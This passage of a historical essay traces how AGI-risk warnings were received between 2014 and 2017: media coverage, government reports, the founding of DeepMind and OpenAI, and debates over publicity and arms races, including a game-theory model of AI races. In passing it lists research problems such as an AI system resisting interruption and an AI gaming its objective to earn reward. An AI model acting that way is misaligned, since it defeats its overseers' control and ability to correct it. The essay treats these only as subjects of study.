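Before 2014 the subject was obscure, but officials did not ignore it entirely. Bostrom had given a keynote on extinction risks at a conference hosted by the US State Department, according to Aeon's *Will humans be around in a billion years*. The physicist Tegmark complained about the general neglect in Edge's *What Should We Be Worried About?* (2013). He argued that even a 1 percent chance of runaway machine intelligence within our lifetime would justify spending at least 1 percent of GDP on studying it and deciding what to do.

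The following spring, Johnny Depp starred in the film *Transcendence* as a scientist who becomes a rogue AI. Tegmark took the opportunity to write a newspaper article to coincide with the film, with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, they wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as "mere science fiction" was tempting but could be the worst mistake in history.

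The film helped them get attention, but it also affected how journalists treated the argument. TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* added "Now that's scary" under its headline and told readers that the movie had "got him thinking". Many people therefore encountered the argument as Hawking's reaction to a film, although it did not depend on the film. Hawking was the most famous of the four, but only Russell worked on AI, and he had co-written the field's standard textbook.

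Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that summer. It argued that machines might overtake people quickly, that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that people therefore needed to work out how to control such a machine before building one. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* reports that supporters compared it to *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book on pesticides that helped start the environmental movement. Bill Gates recommended Bostrom's book. Musk, who helped found OpenAI the following year, promoted it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he told an audience at MIT that building AI was like "summoning the demon".

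In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that Musk's offhand remarks did more to get people talking about AI risk than Hawking's careful article. A cautious statement reminds listeners that discussing the subject can damage a reputation. Musk talked as if he had nothing to be embarrassed about, and journalists who expected a scandal found none. This explanation fits how ridicule works, but a simpler one is that Musk was famous and his remarks were short enough for a headline.

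Journalists often illustrated these stories with the robot from *The Terminator*. In a 2018 interview, Yudkowsky joked that this annoyed people on every side of the debate. The journalist Kelsey Piper said in 2021 that science fiction had damaged work on AI risk, because people imagine robots that loathe humanity and find the idea ridiculous. skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who quotes both of them, thinks that campaigners should accept the comparison. The film and the serious argument share the premises that people may build AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. No one in the film says that Skynet hates people, either. A campaigner who denies any resemblance and then describes machines killing everyone will sound confused or evasive. skluug also suspects that much of what people find silly is the idea of AI exterminating humanity,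 in which case leaving out the robots wouldn't stop the ridicule. skluug's reading of the plot is fair, but neither side had tested how audiences respond.

### The dismissals and the reasons behind them

The attention also brought open mockery. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, and named Musk and Hawking among them.

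Each joke had a real argument behind it. ITIF feared that frightened politicians would cut research or hold back useful products. Ng's point was that nobody can usefully work on overcrowding on Mars before people live there, not that it could never happen. IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0* describes a discussion with Tegmark in which LeCun made a similar point more seriously. He argued that it was premature to research safety mechanisms for a superintelligent AI because nobody knew what form it would take. Tegmark replied that people can think about what might go wrong without knowing exactly what will.

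The White House received a more practical answer in the summer of 2016, when it asked the public for comments on AI. Bostrom's institute at Oxford named four problems that it considered ready for research:

- supervising a system when people can give it only occasional feedback
- making sure that a system has no incentive to resist interruption
- stopping a system from taking its objective too literally, for example by causing problems so that it can earn a reward for solving them
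- inferring what people want from their imperfect behaviour

Researchers could study all four in existing software. This weakens LeCun's objection but does not remove it, because a method that works on a simple program may fail on a superintelligence.

The White House received 161 responses, and the extracts MIRI chose to publish show a wide range of opinion. The Niskanen Center, another think tank, wrote that "fanciful doomsday scenarios belong in science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". The US Chamber of Commerce dismissed fears of rogue AI on the grounds that they assume machines will become sentient. The Chamber was making the mistake Yudkowsky had described, answering the story of Skynet's awakening rather than the technical argument.

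The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence as Bostrom presented it. It blamed the media and prominent people from other disciplines for spreading the idea, a description that fits Hawking and Musk but not Russell. Despite this scepticism, the AAAI asked the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering and to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings.

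By this time, people at large companies were willing to discuss the subject under their own names despite continued ridicule. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI recommended public funding for research on aligning AI with its users' values. Manuel Beltran of Boeing wrote that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

### What governments wrote in 2016 and 2017

On 12 October 2016, the US National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal departments, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The council thought it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed people's broad intelligence in the next 20 years. It noted that the fear of losing control to superintelligent machines had "long been the subject of science fiction stories", and that "some influential industry leaders" had recently drawn attention to it. It concluded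 that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

To support this conclusion, the council argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It said that dealing with existing security, privacy and safety problems would prepare people for harder ones, and that the government should also invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. A companion research plan listed long-term safety among the subjects for federal funding. MIRI, which was more worried about superintelligence than almost anyone, called the result "very promising".

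The argument is reasonable but incomplete. The two sets of policies overlap, but a government that took the fears seriously would probably spend much more on safety research, and it might also try to limit competition between developers or open talks with other countries. The White House's follow-up report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, came out in December 2016 and was about jobs.

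On the same day as the council's report, *Wired* published a conversation between President Barack Obama and Joi Ito of the MIT Media Lab. It ranged from self-driving cars to *Star Trek*, according to MIT News' *President Obama discusses artificial intelligence*. In his remarks on AGI, quoted by MIRI, Obama said it was still "a reasonably long way away" and that he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. He had also spoken to Musk, and he thought it prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general intelligence "developing on the horizon". If it took three or five decades to arrive, he said, people's children or grandchildren would see it coming and "figure it out".

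Obama's plan depended on a long warning. The council had asked researchers what milestones to watch for, and they suggested a robot that could do housework as well as a person, a single method that replaced several specialised ones, and software that could apply what it learned in one task to many others. Large language models arguably reached the last two within a decade. A government that relied on these milestones would have had far less time than Obama expected.

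Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg politician, drafted a resolution asking the European Commission to propose laws on robots. She told an interviewer in Weng's *A European perspective on robot law* that she was not a scientist and had studied Latin, Greek and French literature. Her draft, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), opens with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and Čapek's robots. It also warns, unusually directly for an official document, that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades" and that, if people failed to prepare, this could threaten their control of their own creation and even "the survival of the species".

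Members of the European Parliament removed the warning's references to losing control and to survival before adopting the text in February 2017. Parltrack's *Activities of Mady Delvaux related to 2015/2103(INL)* lists an earlier amendment in which Delvaux herself replaced "within the space of a few decades" with "in a long-term perspective" but left the reference to survival in place. The only part of the warning left in the adopted text, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), is the possibility that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "in the long-term". Members kept the references to Frankenstein's monster and the Golem, as well as a passage on Asimov's laws. They also called for people to have control over intelligent machines at all times, and for research into long-term risks.

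Delano, a Luxembourg news outlet, reported that sources in Brussels called the European Parliament's draft resolution on robotics "far-fetched". SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* (2017), a legal commentary, joked that readers could not tell whether the 19th or the 21st century had inspired the legislators. The resolution still passed, by 451 votes to 138 with 20 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*. But the Parliament could only ask the Commission to propose laws, and most of its requests concerned ordinary robots and who should pay when they cause damage.

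### Ridicule or honest doubt about timing

These texts express more doubt than ridicule. Delvaux's amendment moved the danger further into the future but did not dismiss it. The council noted that Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within ten years, and that it had taken forty. Hassabis now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, so the council's 20-year forecast looks too confident, but it was a common opinion in 2016.

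Most of the machine learning researchers who answered an anonymous survey in 2016 thought that AGI was a long way off. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers, whose combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task within 45 years. Because the survey was anonymous, researchers who expected AGI soon could say so without being ridiculed.

Their answers about danger were less dismissive. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Forty-eight percent wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, and only 12 percent a lower one. Only about a fifth of the researchers Grace's team contacted replied, and those already interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer. Even so, the survey suggests that public debate understated how many researchers were concerned.

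Doubt about timing also doesn't fully explain why governments did so little. The council cited an earlier survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded thought human-level AI at least 50 percent likely by 2040, which was only 24 years away. Governments plan further ahead than that for pensions and nuclear waste. The council had also written that many people compared the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, the AI researcher Bill Hibbard (2016) guessed that officials knew this comparison was too modest and wanted to avoid alarming the public, though he had no direct evidence. A more mundane obstacle was that Obama left office three months after the report came out.

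Doubt about when AGI would arrive probably explains most of the inaction before 2017. Ridicule made it easier for officials to avoid examining that doubt. It continued even after the best reasons for doubt no longer held, and in March 2023 people at a White House press briefing still laughed at a question about extinction from AI.

### How asteroids stopped being a joke

Astronomers who wanted to search for dangerous asteroids faced a similar problem in the early 1990s, when they complained of a "giggle factor" in Washington. Campaigners for AI safety sometimes cite what happened next as proof that films can help. skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who describes a comet hitting Jupiter, then two popular films, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, and political support that "coincided" with them. The order of events suggests that the films played a smaller part than these campaigners claim.

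Experts did the groundwork for tracking asteroids. In 1980 a team led by the physicist Luis Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs, and geologists later identified the crater in Mexico. Congress asked NASA to study the threat, and in 1992 a NASA working group published a plan for a network of telescopes. The group named it the Spaceguard Survey, after a fictional project in an Arthur C. Clarke novel, so the astronomers were not too worried about being associated with science fiction. The plan gave politicians the specific goal of finding nearly all the large asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit, but they didn't pay for the network.

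In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark marks, some about as wide as the Earth. Anyone with a modest telescope could see that large impacts still happened. That same month, a House of Representatives committee called on NASA to plan a catalogue of large asteroids and comets that might threaten the Earth.

In March 1998 astronomers announced that an asteroid might come dangerously close in 2028, and they withdrew the warning a day later. The film *Deep Impact* opened on 8 May. On 21 May, before *Armageddon* opened in July, a NASA official told Congress that the agency would try to find 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre within ten years. The films may have made it easier for politicians to support the search, but the goal came from the experts' earlier reports.

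The films didn't bring the programme much money either. According to NASA's inspector general, the agency was still spending only about $4 million a year on it in 2009. The budget reached $40 million in 2014, the year after a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people. The meteor can explain only part of the rise, because spending had already reached about $20 million in 2012.

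A politician who doubted the danger from asteroids could look at a crater or at photographs of Jupiter, and astronomers could calculate where a particular asteroid would be in thirty years. Before 2017 nobody could offer comparable evidence about AGI. Ord was not optimistic about repeating the success with other catastrophic risks. Asteroid campaigners also had the advantage that publicity wouldn't encourage anyone to create the threat.

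## Warnings that drew in developers, 2010–2016

Some of the people most worried about the dangers of AGI tried to build it or paid others to. Critics therefore say that the warnings helped start two of the companies that led the field for the next decade, DeepMind in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015. This claim has some support in both cases, since DeepMind's founders met their first big investor through people who worried about AGI, and OpenAI's founders were worried themselves.

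### How DeepMind found its money

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg wanted to build AGI regardless of the warnings. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video game designer, took a doctorate in neuroscience to look for ideas for AI. Legg, who had worked at Ben Goertzel's start-up, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he had come to expect AGI around 2028 after reading Ray Kurzweil, a futurist known for his optimism. But in a 2011 interview on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, Legg also called AI his "number 1 risk for this century".

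Ordinary investors were no use to Hassabis and Legg while most of the field considered AGI a joke. In Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* (2021), Legg recalls that they needed someone "crazy enough to fund an AGI company". Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was a good candidate because he was already helping to pay for the Singularity Summit, an annual conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. Hassabis and Legg spoke there in August 2010. According to LittleSis, a database of influential people, Hassabis met Thiel through the conference.

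Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting. Business Insider, citing the *New York Times*, reports that he talked to Thiel about chess and why good players value the different strengths of the bishop and the knight. Thiel agreed to see the founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, DeepMind's first significant funding. Nothing in this account suggests that fear persuaded him. The people who worried about AGI had created one of the few places where two little-known researchers could discuss it with a billionaire and expect him to listen.

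Fear did bring in later investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, became concerned about AI after reading Yudkowsky, and his fund ended up with about 1 percent of DeepMind. Musk also bought a stake. In June 2014 he told the television channel CNBC that he wasn't looking for a return. He wanted to "keep an eye on what's going on" because AI might have a dangerous outcome, and he mentioned *The Terminator*. By then his stake had done little to reduce that danger. Google had bought DeepMind in January for a reported £400 million, and Musk had started to worry about Google.

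### The case for building first

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and others of abandoning its nonprofit mission. The case put years of private emails on the public record, many of them during the trial in Oakland in April and May 2026. According to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict therefore did not settle why the founders started OpenAI. The emails are better evidence of their motives than the testimony, because the founders wrote them before they fell out.

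Bostrom's *Superintelligence* influenced both Musk and Altman. Musk promoted it in 2014. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended the book as the best thing he had seen on the subject. A week later he called on governments to regulate the technology.

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether people could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran. Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation".

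Altman started from the danger of AGI, but he also had to assume that nobody could prevent it, that it mattered a great deal who built it first, and that his group would be a better builder than Google. He gave no argument in the email for the first assumption, although the rest of the plan depended on it. Someone could accept everything Bostrom said about the danger and still reject that assumption. Bostrom had also warned in the book that rival projects might neglect safety to win, which is a reason not to add another rival.

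OpenAI's founders planned for safety. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* lists the trial exhibits, including a June 2015 email in which Altman says safety should be "a first-class requirement". In October he proposed a safety board that would act as a "second key" before the lab released anything dangerous. Musk replied that governance was critical because he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

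Musk traced his own decision to an argument with Larry Page, Google's co-founder. He testified that Page had dismissed his worries about safety and called him a "speciesist", someone who unfairly favours his own species, according to Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2*. He wanted a counterweight to Google, which he said had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent", AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports. In November 2015 he suggested calling the new lab "Freemind", to contrast it with what he considered DeepMind's plan to rule everyone. He wrote in the same exchange that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief", so he would give the lab as much time as it needed, even at the expense of SpaceX and Tesla. This exchange is the clearest evidence that belief in the danger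 of AI led someone to build it.

Much of the fear was about who would control AGI, a different problem from alignment. According to AP's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Testifies in High-stakes Court Bout with Elon Musk*, Altman testified that OpenAI was started partly because no one person should control AGI. Spreading the technology widely might prevent a monopoly, but it would not make a badly aligned system safe and would put that system in more hands.

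In January 2016, someone raised this objection with Musk and sent him blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?* Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that "Open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. He wrote that the lab could share less of its science as it got closer to building AGI, although sharing everything helped recruitment in the meantime, and Musk answered "Yup".

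OpenAI's founders started the lab partly because they thought Google was careless, and they were competing with Google's DeepMind before they announced it. On the morning of the launch, 11 December 2015, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the new staff, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk, OpenAI's main backer, wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In April 2016 he asked Jensen Huang to sell OpenAI an early unit of a new Nvidia supercomputer, and described the lab's goal as safe AGI, "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions". That December he told colleagues at another of his companies that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake, because its "sense of urgency is not as high".

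Fear was probably not the only motive. In 2015 Altman predicted that AI would probably bring about "the end of the world" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*), and added that there would be some great companies in the meantime. The judge in the 2026 trial was sceptical of Musk too, pointing out that he was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks, AP reports. Ambitious people can usually find a public-spirited reason for what they already want to do, so if Musk and Altman would have started an AI lab anyway, the warnings mainly affected how they described it. The emails cannot settle this, though Musk had little need to pretend when writing privately to someone who already agreed with him.

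### Altman's charge against Yudkowsky

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had interested "many of us" in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded when the subject was far outside respectable opinion, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. Altman was partly teasing, but he also thought the safest course was for AGI to arrive soon and improve gradually, so he had reason to count acceleration as an achievement. Smoking Robot, a newsletter that covered the exchange, quotes Yudkowsky writing two months earlier that, as far as he could remember, he and Altman had never met, so any influence on Altman must have come through Yudkowsky's writing and its readers.

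Yudkowsky had already blamed Musk in a 2021 Twitter post, writing that nothing else Musk had done could make up for the harm of launching OpenAI. He believed that people working on AGI had begun to cooperate, and that Musk had wrecked this by shifting the focus to who would own the technology. On this account, the warnings were correct, but Musk responded to them badly.

That answer is fair about blame, but it doesn't contradict Altman's claim about cause. Musk and Altman acted partly because they believed the warnings, and it was foreseeable that some rich and confident people would respond to a dangerous technology by deciding to build it themselves. Yudkowsky had also set out to build superintelligence when he founded his institute in 2000, and only later concluded that the default result would be disastrous.

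Defenders of the outcome can argue that somebody was going to lead the field, and that founders who feared AGI were better than founders who dismissed the fear. There is some evidence for this. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published a method for training AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour, and developers later used versions of it to make chatbots follow instructions. But companies with no interest in existential risk also wanted chatbots to follow instructions, so they would probably have developed something similar.

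Musk now accepts part of the charge, telling *The Economist* in July 2026 that backing OpenAI had ended up speeding up the AI race, The News International reports. He pointed to Anthropic, a third leading lab, founded by former OpenAI leaders who he said had lost trust in Altman.

### Would it have happened anyway?

The strongest reason to doubt that the warnings mattered much is a result from 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered an annual contest in which programs label photographs. Their entry was a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of numerical connections, and they trained it in less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games. It failed to include the right label among its five guesses for 15.3 percent of the images, compared with 26.2 percent for the next best entry.

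Hardware was also getting cheaper, for reasons unrelated to AGI. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) estimated that the computing power per dollar of graphics processors doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. Gamers paid for much of the early improvement.

Large companies saw that neural networks could improve search, translation, speech recognition and advertising. Google bought the Toronto group's small company in 2013. Facebook hired Yann LeCun that year to run a new AI lab, and Baidu hired Andrew Ng in 2014. Both men publicly dismissed fears of superintelligence, so warnings can hardly explain why they took the jobs. In 2017 a team largely at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. AI would have become much more capable in these years even without events like the Singularity Summit.

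The funders persuaded by these warnings made more difference to labs that had AGI as their explicit goal. DeepMind needed only a couple of million dollars to get started, but almost nobody would provide it, so a single willing investor mattered a great deal. Without that investor, Hassabis might have found another after the 2012 result, when money for neural networks became much easier to raise. DeepMind would then have been delayed by two or three years, though this is a guess.

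Musk testified that he came up with the idea and name for OpenAI, recruited the key people and provided all the initial funding, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million*. The emails partly support him, since he insisted on an independent nonprofit and told the others to announce $1 billion in commitments rather than $100 million. They also show that Altman proposed the lab and was already looking for other donors. OpenAI says those donors eventually gave more than $90 million, over twice as much as Musk.

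Neither sum was enough to compete with Google. In January 2018 Musk told the founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure", as Field records. OpenAI became a serious rival after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Microsoft's reasons were commercial. In an internal email that year, its chief technology officer worried that Microsoft was years behind Google in large-scale machine learning.

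OpenAI did affect when chatbots reached the public. When it released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had a comparable chatbot that it had kept from the public, and it rushed out a competitor within months. Without OpenAI, another company would probably have released a popular chatbot, perhaps a year or more later. No one has measured this delay, and people's estimates of it tend to depend on their opinion of OpenAI. The evidence fits a modest version of the charge, that the warnings caused AGI labs to appear a few years earlier and more of them to compete, but that the technology they used was coming anyway.

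### A small audience

These warnings turned only a handful of people into founders or funders. These people got the argument from a specialist conference, a dense book by a philosopher, and one another. Musk also tried to reach the government privately. He testified that he had warned Obama about AI in 2015, according to Tech Times' *Elon Musk Says He Warned Obama About AI Risks* (2026).

OpenAI's founders thought about the public mainly as an audience for their announcement. Musk saw "a lot of value to having the public root for us to succeed", and he wanted a name that didn't sound too ominous. But he also told Altman that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent". The founders put their private project to build AGI ahead of the public campaign for rules. Altman had been preparing a letter calling for regulation, but in June 2015 he told Musk that the right plan was to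 wait until the lab was under way before releasing the letter.

This history is weak evidence against warning the general public about AI. Most people frightened by a film cannot hire Sutskever or buy a supercomputer, but they can vote for politicians who promise to regulate AI developers. Warnings that reach only rich and technically skilled people miss most of those who might want to restrain them.

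Mass publicity also reaches rich people, and newspapers that investors read reported Musk's comparison of developing AI to summoning a demon. The harm from such publicity depends on how many people in the audience could build AGI but have not yet thought of trying. In 2010, one convert with a few million dollars was enough to start a lab. By 2016, the big technology companies already had labs, and another alarming article was unlikely to tell them anything new. Governments had far more money but still showed little interest in AGI.

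## The 2017 argument that a low profile delays an arms race

In May 2017 a contributor to LessWrong suggested that governments' lack of interest in AGI might be making everyone safer. The post, *AGI and Mainstream Culture*, began with two recent episodes of the British television series *Doctor Who*. In "Smile", robots whose job is to keep people happy start killing those who grieve. In "Extremis", aliens rehearse an invasion of Earth in a simulation full of conscious people. The contributor thought the common theme was probably a coincidence, but wondered what would happen if the public stopped finding such ideas silly. The argument takes up one paragraph and runs roughly as follows:

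1. While people associate AGI with *The Terminator*, they find it "laughable, nerdy, and unrealistic".
2. Once they see it as something that could let whoever builds it first take over the world, an arms race will start sooner.
3. The later an arms race starts, the more time safety research has to catch up with AI progress.
4. People who care about safety should therefore keep the subject out of the mainstream if they can.

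The low-profile argument holds that stories about killer robots were useful because they kept people from taking AGI seriously, which would delay an arms race. Most people who worried about AGI complained that these stories made them look foolish.

It is hard to know how many people agreed, because anyone who believed the argument had a reason not to publicise it. Some were cautious. When a reader asked another LessWrong contributor whether it was wise to post about AI arms races, the contributor said they had first discussed it in two private conversations. The people consulted thought a forum post would do more good than harm, but the contributor wanted careful agreement before anyone took the idea to governments. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo later changed his mind about secrecy.

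### The first replies

The 2017 post expressed uncertainty about its own argument. If AGI became a mainstream subject, safety research would attract more talented people and more government money, so a low profile might gain time but leave the field much smaller. The post's only request was that people think about this before spreading awareness further.

One reader found the argument very weak because they expected publicity to affect safety research much more than the chance of an arms race. Recruitment and funding, they argued, depend more directly on what the public thinks. They added that campaigners were mostly spreading awareness of the risk, not of what AI could do, though the two are hard to separate.

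The same reader raised a better objection by asking why political leaders who understood AGI would compete rather than cooperate. The usual case for racing treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects this case, partly because a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. Grace (2026) similarly argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor, however much the competitors talk about racing. If leaders saw the matter this way, taking AGI seriously would slow them down. The low-profile argument can still hold if leaders notice what they could gain from AGI before they understand the danger, but in 2017 nobody knew which would come first.

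In another exchange, a reader observed that the atomic scientists had campaigned for control of the bomb after 1945 but had not prevented an arms race. The reply was that this was a single case. The same reader then suggested a compromise of educating people working on AGI but not the general public, since particle physics and gene editing both function without much public understanding. But warnings had already reached a small, technically skilled audience that included OpenAI's founders.

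Someone else asked whether people on LessWrong could change public opinion about AI at all, and thought the whole discussion was a fantasy if they couldn't. The forum had no control over Hollywood or Google, but the publicity of 2014 had started with a handful of people, including Bostrom, whose work LessWrong's readers knew well. Those readers probably had some influence over whether famous people talked about AGI, and very little over what companies built or showed the public.

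### Attention hazards

Bostrom (2011) had already described the general problem in *Information Hazards*, which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when people spread true information that may cause harm. One type is the attention hazard, in which "the mere drawing of attention" to a potent idea increases the risk, even if the idea is already public. A person who wants to do harm has to work out which of countless options are worth pursuing. If defenders talk constantly about viral weapons, they help their enemies choose.

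The same reasoning applies to a government looking for an advantage over its rivals. Any defence ministry could have found Good's 1965 paper on ultraintelligent machines in a library, along with thousands of other proposals for decisive new technologies, most of them useless. The ministry would learn from a loud public debate about AGI which of these to read. Bostrom adds that simply showing that something is possible can encourage others to attempt it, because they then know the effort won't be wasted.

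However, Bostrom does not recommend silence. Clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, since people infer that it must be valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. He also lists a signalling hazard, the danger that able researchers will avoid a subject because it attracts crackpots. Leaving AGI associated with *The Terminator* carries this danger, so his paper gives theoretical support to both sides of the debate. He accepts that studying existential risk might do more harm than good, but hopes it does not, and does not try to measure either effect.

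### A model of an AI race

The low-profile argument also depends on a race being dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of one. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can speed up by neglecting safety. The model has five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which falls at random between 0 and µ.
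- *µ* is the highest possible capability. When it is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as it minds a disaster).

The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds the AI. The AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. If it works, the team that built it gets a payoff of 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*. If it causes a disaster, everyone gets 0. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

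Two bitter rivals can be modelled with *n* = 2, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2. If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each thinks it has an even chance of winning. If a completely safe team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.005. Winning is worth 1 more to it than losing, so this raises its expected payoff by 0.005. But it also has a 50 percent chance of winning with an AI that is now 1 percent likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by the same amount. It gains nothing by cutting safety, so both teams stay completely safe and the risk of disaster is zero.

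If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability. A team with a capability of 1.8 chooses 0.9, while a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses 0.2, taking a greater risk because it knows that it will probably lose. Averaged over every possible pair of teams, the risk of disaster is 33 percent.

When both teams know both capabilities, only the size of the lead matters. Suppose it is 0.2. If the leader were completely safe, its rival could win by cutting safety to just under 0.8. The leader would have to respond by cutting its own safety, and the two would keep undercutting each other until the leader's safety had fallen to 0.2. The rival would stop there, because it could win only by taking no precautions at all, which would guarantee a disaster. The leader therefore wins, but with safety of only 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80 percent. A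 leader with a lead of 1 or more can be completely safe and still win, but close contests are common enough to make the average risk 42 percent.

The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster for other cases:

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *µ* = 2, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
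| Two teams, *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, knowing how capable the teams are increases the danger, because weak teams learn that they need to gamble and strong teams learn that someone is close behind them. This gives laboratories a reason to hide their progress from one another. It has no direct bearing on whether AGI should have a low profile in newspapers, because every team in the model already knows that AI is worth winning.

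The number of teams is more relevant to the 2017 post. If publicity leads three more governments to enter a two-team race, the risk in the model rises from zero to 60 percent, even when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. That is a higher risk than if the original two teams knew each other's capabilities as well as their own. But extra teams do not always raise the risk. When skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, more competitors make it more likely that the winner is a strong team with no need to take risks.

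### What the model leaves out

No time passes in Armstrong and colleagues' model, so safety research can't accumulate and a delay has no value. The model therefore doesn't test the claim that a later race would be safer. *To regulate or not* (2019), another theoretical model, fills part of this gap. It finds that the time needed to achieve AI supremacy plays a crucial role, alongside the risk of setbacks and of punishment for unsafe behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't include a regulator who could impose such punishment.

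More time could also plausibly help safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would leave less time and fewer resources for alignment research and make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) quotes an earlier warning that a military use of AI is riskiest just after it becomes possible, before people have found its faults. Intense competition gives states a reason to deploy systems during that period.

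The model fixes the number of teams in advance, so it can't show whether publicity attracts competitors. It also assumes that each team knows exactly how much danger it creates when it cuts safety. Real developers have to guess, and some guess very low. A public campaign that corrected them could make a race safer, but the model excludes that effect. Armstrong and colleagues also note in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust and so make agreements harder to reach. They list building trust and merging rival teams among the best ways to reduce the danger, and both are difficult for people who hide their work.

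### The physicists who tried to keep fission quiet

Physicists faced a similar choice in 1939, when a few realised that splitting uranium atoms might make a bomb possible. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart used letters and interviews to reconstruct how they tried to keep the idea from Germany.

The campaign began with Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. In a chain reaction, a splitting atom releases neutrons that split other atoms. In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought, correctly at the time, that his idea for a chain reaction was unworkable, and they were unused to keeping science secret.

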